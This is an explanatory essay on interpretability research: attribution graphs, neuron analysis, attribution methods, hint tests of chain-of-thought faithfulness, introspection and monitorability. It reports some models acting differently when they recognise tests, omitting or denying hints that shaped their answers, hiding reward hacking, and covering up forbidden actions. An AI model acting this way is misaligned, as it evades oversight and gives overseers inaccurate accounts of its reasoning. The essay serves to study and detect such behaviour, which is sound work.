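The first sum runs over the layers, where y is an MLP block's real output and ŷ is the transcoder's imitation of it. The second runs over the features, where a is a feature's activation, w is the overall size of the weights through which it affects the output, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so strengthening a feature that is already strongly active adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features, which reduces the kind of distortion that lowered "dog" to 0.95.

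Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the easy cases did not inflate the score.)

A replacement model that matches the original's output half the time cannot explain a particular output. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore correct the transcoder's errors by adding *error nodes*, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The adjusted replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because these adjustments guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps.

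The researchers use this to calculate an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others and how strongly. One feature's influence on another is its activation times the weight between them. A feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature contributes 2 to that feature's input, and all such contributions add up. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Automatic pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behavior. Hundreds of nodes still remain, which researchers sort by hand into groups with related meanings.

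The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening on that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". If the model uses that step, replacing Texas with another state should change its answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

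Lindsey and colleagues did the same with a medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and the graph showed active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. They call the example a simple textbook case and warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers.

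### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Adding two small numbers is one of the most thoroughly traced computations in a commercial language model. Both of Anthropic's 2025 papers examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what each active feature responds to, so on this narrow task they could describe a feature completely, without guessing from a few examples.

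The graph splits into parallel routes. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for "the sum is near 92". A second route works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues also describe an intermediate route of moderate precision. The results combine to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

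The model needs the lookup step because a single feature cannot detect all the sums that equal 5, and only those, directly from the two numbers. A feature activates when the total of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose a feature gets some points for the first number and some for the second, and activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The points for these two sums add up to the same total as the points for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers appear in the same positions. At least one of the other two sums must then pass the threshold as well, and neither equals 5. A network built this way has to recognize particular pairs first and combine them afterwards.

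Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as it would if it kept the size and worked out the last digit from 9 + 9. However, suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the approximate-size features weakened the size estimate and left the last-digit route alone.

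The most convincing check comes from an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which contains no plus sign. The same lookup feature activates there, just where the model has to supply the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the last digits to add are 9 and 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the change one would expect from the feature's label, which was based on simple sums. They leave for future work the question of how the model recognizes that a reference calls for addition.

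The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same parallel routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation differs from its computation because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding is whatever gradient descent happened to produce.

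The graph is incomplete, so it could have missed a carrying step, but the interventions are direct evidence for the parallel routes. The difference matters to anyone who uses the reply to guess how the model might fail. Schoolbook addition typically goes wrong when someone forgets the carry, which here would give 85. Disrupting the model's last-digit route gave 98, a number of about the right size with the wrong ending. (Researchers have since tested models' accounts of themselves in many other settings.)

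### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they had invented the method and had full access to the model, which their own company developed. They add that even the successful explanations capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and that the published examples are biased toward cases where the tools work well.

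Error nodes are one reason the explanation is incomplete. They influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph leads into them and nobody can label them, so a path that reaches an error node ends there. They are useful because they measure how much the explanation leaves out.

The method also doesn't explain attention. It copies the original model's attention patterns, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the graph leaves out a crucial mechanism. When the model supplies the opposite of "small" in French, "antonym" and "large" interact partly by changing where attention goes.

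A transcoder can also reproduce a network's output while misrepresenting the steps that led to it. In toy logic networks whose workings are known in advance, a cross-layer transcoder can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The sparsity penalty encourages this because the shortcuts need fewer active features. Researchers can use interventions to catch such errors, but only the ones they think to look for.

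### Features that change and tools that lose to simpler ones

A sparse autoencoder, like the model it describes, starts training from random numbers, so two runs on the same model can produce different sets of features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failures of the method, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and single concepts that split into several features. One run may have a feature for cars where another has separate features for red cars and blue cars. Neither is wrong, but an explanation of a decision in terms of "the car feature" depends partly on which run the researcher used.

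Researchers also have difficulty telling a good set of features from a bad one. Sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable even in untrained networks with random weights. Good scores on the common measures are therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

Practical tests are more informative, and many of the results were disappointing. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the findings of a team that spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team also saw no sign that the error in the autoencoders' copies was going away.

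In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda divided the results by type of task. He called sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for researchers who don't know what is happening in a model and want ideas. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, the autoencoders' features perform worse than much cruder tools. One is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations. Another is a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change behavior.

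Most of the detailed successes also come from small or lightweight models and short prompts. The behavior that now worries developers tends to appear in the largest models, during long tasks in which the model writes pages of reasoning and uses other software. Google DeepMind's team say that most techniques work poorly in these cases. A graph explains one token, but a long task involves thousands, each of which depends partly on random sampling and on replies from outside the model.

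### Are the neurons readable after all?

In 2026 several groups returned to analyzing neurons, which the field had largely abandoned. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and introduced a tracing method that uses those neurons. Because neurons are part of the real computation, a graph made from them needs neither an imitation of the MLP blocks nor error nodes to correct it.

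In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much more sweeping argument, that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata, who wrote the paper, had helped to produce some of those examples and works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The paper includes a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately, as "neuron poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

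Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron spreads during training from its original meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might well call the combination arbitrary.

The 90% figure is imprecise, as Cammarata explains. It depends on how many weak activations to count and on what qualifies as a single function. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers might disagree about whether these are one theme or three.

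Two groups published more systematic evidence in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's expert-block neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would activate in a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

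In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for an Anthropic research program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

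Within days, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model. In 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep the rise in prediction error at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons.

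These findings are compatible because they answer different questions. There is now fairly good evidence that a typical neuron has a describable role, much better evidence than most researchers would have guessed in 2023. But explaining an output also requires following how the neurons act together. Goodfire's test kept 320 expert neurons per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 to produce one token. A researcher could understand each of these neurons and still be unable to explain why the model produced that token.

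Practical results so far are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons selected for the task usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using selected neurons to change a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in a model.

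### Complete understanding or useful results

Mechanistic interpretability originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but two of the leading teams have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge progress by results on a measurable task.

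They gave several reasons. Progress towards complete understanding, including their own, had disappointed them. Newer models also show behavior worth studying directly, such as cheating and deception. Some obstacles also seemed hard to overcome. One is *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network may compensate when researchers disable one part, so the experiment understates what the disabled part normally does.

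When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a very partial understanding of the model, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better method for this task than the subtraction.

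Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on December 3 that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully, but had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons are more urgent than Google DeepMind's. Claude and other systems had engaged in unwanted behavior, such as cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and this behavior needs to be explained. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic's chief executive had bet on interpretability as a reliable way to diagnose models, and the new priorities look like an attempt to diagnose them without first understanding them fully.

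One tool that fits the new priorities translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of activations into a description, and the second tries to recover the activations from the description alone. The reward is for accurate recovery, and nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions that are true or even readable. They nevertheless became more informative as training went on, and Anthropic used them while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They brought to light cases where the model had apparently recognized a test without saying so, which the researchers then confirmed by other methods. (Anthropic and others also build monitors on internal activity.)

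*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online critique, argues that the pragmatic approach will displace efforts to understand models. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of effort, and if researchers judge this work against easier methods that ignore the internals, the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critique counts the translated activations as a failure on both sides, because nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which phrase, and the translation may include thoughts the model never had.

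The Google DeepMind team's partial answer is that a measurable task can itself test understanding. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers had to find it without knowing what it was. The DeepMind team also say they can't rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed, and they don't want everyone to abandon it.

Present evidence favors the pragmatic side, whose methods have already corrected a misleading safety test on a commercial model. But these methods don't offer the certainty that complete understanding seemed to promise. Complete understanding was appealing partly because it might let developers say for certain that a model contains no deception. A steering vector addresses a problem that somebody has already noticed, and although searches have found hidden goals in some models, finding none in another model doesn't show that it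 has none.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also change the training so that the resulting network is easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues group several such methods as "interpretability by design". Some force most of a network's weights to be zero, while others limit how many features can be active at once or how many earlier words the attention mechanism can use.

The braking network shows how sparse weights can help. Suppose training had allowed each hidden unit to receive only one input, so that A depends on closeness alone and B on speed alone. If B's weight on speed and its weight in the score are both positive, extra speed can never lower the score, at any distance. Checking these two weights is enough to rule out the dangerous fault in the original network, which braked at half speed but not at full speed. However, the sparse network is less flexible. It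 cannot give speed more weight when an object is close, because no unit receives both inputs.

In a large network the restriction is looser but works in the same way. If each of 100 units takes input from all 100 units in the layer before, there are 10,000 connections. If each can take input from only five, there are 500, and tracing a unit back two layers leads to at most 25 others. The design guarantees that the list of connections is short and exact, with no imitation and no error nodes, but not that every unit on the list stands for something a person can name.

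The usual objection to networks with few connections is that they take too much computation. They need more units to do the same work, and current AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so the chips gain little from the scattered zeros that missing connections leave. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team acknowledged some progress but saw no sign that these methods would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

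In 2022 Anthropic tried *softmax linear units*, which replace the function that determines how strongly neurons activate. The change increased the share of neurons that seemed to match human concepts, but it made the model perform worse. An extra normalization step restored the performance, but the researchers came to suspect that it worked partly by letting superposition back in through small activations, which would offset some of the gain in interpretability.

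However, a network can become easier to interpret without performing worse. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, using later improvements that other researchers had devised only to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. InceptionV1 only classifies pictures, and nobody has yet shown that the same would happen in a frontier language model.

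## Experiments on whether explanations are true to the model

Networks designed to be readable are still rare, so people who want reasons from a deployed model mostly rely on post-hoc explanations. These are either scores for how much each input mattered or explanations the model writes itself. Checking whether they are faithful is hard because nobody has the true explanation of a large network to compare them with. Researchers instead change something whose effect they know, such as the weights or the question, and check whether the explanation changes to match.

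### Maps that outlasted the weights

A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels identified as responsible for the output, so a map for "dog" should highlight the dog. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so any map that reflects that learning must change.

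Randomizing the network's higher layers changed plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would move if each pixel changed slightly, and maps from a popular method called Grad-CAM. It barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, a simple filter with no training, produces pictures similar to the guided maps. Someone who sees a neatly outlined dog may conclude that the network found the dog, when the method has mostly traced the outlines in the photograph.

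A map that fails this test stays the same when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones, so it can't explain what the network learned. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, and the map may still misrepresent what they do.

### Same decision, different reasons

A few years later, Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to the same predictions in four tasks and measured how similarly the methods ranked the inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

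*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. It made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, each between two models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of cases, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The type of model mattered most. Rankings usually agreed between two tree-based models, but agreed much less between a tree-based model and a linear one, which adds up weighted inputs. In one illustration, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but SHAP ranks prior convictions first for the tree-based model and age first for the linear model.

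A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender considers income and repayment record, each either good (1) or poor (0), and all four combinations are equally common. One model multiplies the two numbers and approves the loan if the result is above 0.5. Another calculates 0.8 × income + 0.4 × record and approves if the total is above 1. Both approve only people who are good on both counts, so their decisions always match. For an applicant with a good income and a poor record, whom both models refuse, SHAP gives these credits:

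| Model | Income | Repayment record |
|---|---|---|
| Income × record | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.8 × income + 0.4 × record | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The poor record has the larger score in the first model, and the good income has the larger score in the second. A decision tree can represent the first rule exactly, but a linear model cannot multiply its inputs together. Thackshanaramana proves that if the real pattern involves this kind of interaction, more data will not close the gap between the two types of model.

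None of this shows that the explanations are unfaithful. The models in the study agree on the final yes or no, but SHAP describes the scores behind it, which can differ. Each row of the table is correct about its own model. The study's figures for models of the same type may also overstate how closely their explanations agree. When Thackshanaramana trained such models on the same portion of the data, their rankings matched perfectly, which suggests that the models were nearly identical. The danger is that an applicant who is told "your record was the main reason" may take it as a fact about their finances, when SHAP would have produced another reason for a different model making the same decision.

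Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices such as how to fill in a missing input. They argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is "usually ill-posed", and that researchers should report these choices along with the scores. This is a good reply to Krishna and colleagues' result, because conflicting methods can both be right, as the two calculations about speed in the braking network were. It doesn't defend the maps that failed the 2018 test, because the answer to any sensible question about a trained network depends on the training. Reporting the choices also helps only readers who understand them, and few loan applicants do.

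### What one explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a correct attribution can still be a poor guide to what the model will do. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) builds on this concern to define an *informative* explanation. The definition starts with every function that the model could be, given what the user knows about it. Seeing the output for one input eliminates the functions that would have given a different output, and seeing the explanation eliminates some more. The explanation is informative if the functions that remain can label a random sample of other inputs in fewer ways than the functions that remained after seeing the output alone.

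Suppose a braking model's score is 0.8 at a speed of 0.8, and the explanation is the slope at that point, −0.5. If there is no limit on how sharply the score can bend, it could fall below zero at speed 0.81, so we can't infer from the slope whether the vehicle would brake there. But if the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of speed, the score at speed 0.9 must be between 0.74 and 0.76, so the vehicle will brake.

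Günther and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for tabular data, such as loan records. Slopes are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Collecting a finite number of explanations instead of one does not help. Slopes and SHAP scores become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. The results suggest supplying a guarantee about the model's smoothness or simplicity with the explanation, though for a large network somebody would first have to establish that guarantee.

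### Tests that pick different winners

If explanations conflict, an obvious next step is to score each one for faithfulness and keep the best. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the scores can conflict too. They examine three published tests:

- *Sufficiency* keeps only the inputs that the explanation picks out and measures how far the model's score falls. A faithful explanation should cause a small fall.
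- *Comprehensiveness* removes those inputs and keeps the others. A faithful explanation should cause a large fall.
- *Infidelity* changes the inputs in many ways, uses the attribution scores to predict how the model's score will change, and averages the squared errors. A faithful explanation should have small errors.

For each pair of tests, Shanklin and colleagues prove that there is a model, an input and two explanations that the tests rank in opposite orders. For example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about a vehicle with a camera and a radar that can both detect a pedestrian. Its braking score is 0.8 if either sensor detects one, plus 0.2 if the vehicle is going fast. When both sensors detect a pedestrian and the vehicle is going fast, the score is 1. One explanation names the camera and the other names the speed. Sufficiency ranks the camera higher, because the camera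 alone gives a score of 0.8 and speed alone gives 0.2. Comprehensiveness ranks speed higher, because removing it lowers the score by 0.2, while removing the camera changes nothing if the radar still detects the pedestrian.

| Explanation | Score lost by keeping only this input | Score lost by removing this input |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.2 | 0 |
| Speed | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The camera ranks higher on sufficiency because it produces most of the score alone. On comprehensiveness, the speed ranks higher, because the radar makes up for a missing camera but nothing makes up for missing speed. Both tests measure something real. An engineer needs sufficiency to find out what set off the brakes and comprehensiveness to find out which sensor the vehicle can't do without.

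Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people must justify a test of faithfulness by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The law and its purpose settle some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure but leave others open. An auditor therefore learns very little from a company's claim that its explanations are faithful unless the company names the test it used.

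### Planting a hint

Language models can also explain themselves in words. Many write out visible reasoning before they answer, and it reads much like a person thinking aloud. To find out whether it reflects what drove the answer, researchers plant a cause of their own:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer.
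3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

This design lets researchers test an explanation without having the true one to compare it with. They can't see everything that produced the answer, but they can check whether the explanation mentions the one factor they know contributed to it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they reordered the answer choices in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned the pattern.

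Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that included it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is faithful. Models that learned through further training to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

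The largest rerun, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer supposedly taken from the key without permission. With written hints like these, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young then judged the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. In the second, a keyword search passed any reasoning that contained words like "professor", and three other models judged the rest.

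| Model | Mentions the hint, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Mentions the hint, judged by keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

Across all 12 models the rates were 69.7% and 82.6%. The size of a model predicted almost nothing.

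These rates are much higher than in 2025, but changes in the test may account for most of the rise. DeepSeek-R1 went from 39% to 74.8%, and Young suggests that this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated. The choice of judge can also change which hints look worst. With Sonnet as the judge, models mentioned the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate of any hint, while the keyword method put the rate at 97.3%, the highest. If a model notes the professor's view, works through the question and then agrees, its reasoning would pass the keyword search, but a stricter judge might reasonably fail it.

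Models can also switch answers by accident. Young tried a sixth hint that added no text and just moved the hinted answer to position (A). It produced 186 switches in 5,976 attempts, or about 3%, so accidents are probably no more common than that. But the "earlier conversation" hint, which had the lowest rate of mention at 35.5%, produced only 650 switches. If 186 of those were accidents, with no influence to mention, the rate of mention among the rest would be close to 50%.

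Young also compared the reasoning with the final reply. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the reply about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. Another possible explanation is that the models were told to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves most things out. Either way, a user who can see only the reply will usually not learn that the hint influenced the answer.

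Other experiments help show when models leave cues out of their explanations. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention planted cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarizes, gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases where models denied seeing a hint while using one, writing "I don't see any hints in this question".

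Young tested open-weight models released no later than early 2026. Such models trail the best commercial ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the systems companies sell at the end of the year. The broader finding that a sensible explanation can leave out what changed the answer has held up since 2023.

### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of parts, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave most of them out.

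Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the test marked at least 80% of accounts as unfaithful. They then put those accounts through other tests. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the text. In many settings more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful accounts passed, and in one setting 60% did. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for B, and those arguments then lead it to answer B.

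They also gave the models more attempts, because if an account left out the hint only for lack of space, another might include it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the model gemma-3-4b-it had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks because users normally see one attempt, not 16. If attempts are independent, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of them will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, and they don't claim that all explanations are faithful. But a doctor who asks why a model changed its diagnosis needs to know what changed it, and an explanation that omits this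 can mislead as badly as a false one.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Researchers didn't ask the models in the hint experiments to examine their internal states, so those experiments don't show whether models can do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which didn't match its computation, but it might still have had access to other parts of its internal state.

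*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, tested whether models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey recorded a concept's activation pattern and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model beforehand that this might happen, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, got both right about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the most favorable layer and strength.

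In 100 control trials with no injection, the model never reported an injected concept, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also checked that the injection didn't just make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In the successful trials, the model reported something unusual before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

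In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for that word to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often called the word intentional and made up a reason for it. So the model's answer depended on its internal state, and a researcher could get it to give a false account by changing that state.

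In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald replicated the injection test in large open-weight models. They found that these models could often detect that something had happened without being able to tell what. When the models guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things such as "apple".

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tests whether a model can predict its own behavior better than a control model trained on the same records of that behavior. A model with information about itself that outsiders lack should do better. After training, Llama 3 70B correctly predicted features of its own answers about 49% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them about 32% of the time. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

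These results are good evidence that some models have a little access to their own states. But an accident investigator could not rely on a model's reports about itself when models miss four out of five planted thoughts even under the best conditions. Detecting a strong artificial signal is also probably easier for a model than reporting why it produced an ordinary output.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

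A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing out any reasoning. Hint experiments therefore test visible reasoning where the model needs it least, and may understate how faithful such reasoning is on harder tasks.

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in a single step of computation, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back as input for the next step. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add two small numbers in one step, so its description of carrying the 1 made no difference to the sum. A model that has to multiply two eight-digit numbers and can't do it in one step must write down partial results and use them. That text is part of the computation, so changing a digit in it would change the answer.

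A model's written reasoning can be useful without being a complete account. Supervisors mostly want to know whether it reveals something harmful, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This is usually called *monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures it by giving the reasoning to a second model that looks for a particular behavior. The score is the share of bad cases the second model catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. Catching 90% and clearing 80% gives 0.72, while flagging everything gives zero. Reading the reasoning worked better than looking only at what the model did, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

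The usefulness of visible reasoning depends on the model still having to write its reasoning down, which nothing guarantees. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called visible reasoning a promising but possibly fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examines which decisions affect how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. It uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model performs when it can't write out any reasoning, since a model that does well this way depends less on written reasoning. The second is *controllability*, how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when asked. High controllability is a bad sign because reasoning that a model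 can easily change may reveal less about how it reached its answer.

The study found that lower perplexity in the *base model*, the version that has only learned to predict text, improves a model's ability to work without visible reasoning, as do certain changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning, training by trial and error for reward, can increase controllability, and so can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It also warns that the measures of both this ability and controllability are imperfect. For example, a model that can do without written reasoning may still write out everything important.

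The finding about perplexity is the most troubling of these, because developers aim for lower perplexity when they train a base model. A developer could use less reinforcement learning or avoid a particular architecture, but can hardly avoid making the base model better at prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI has. Architecture became a public worry in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

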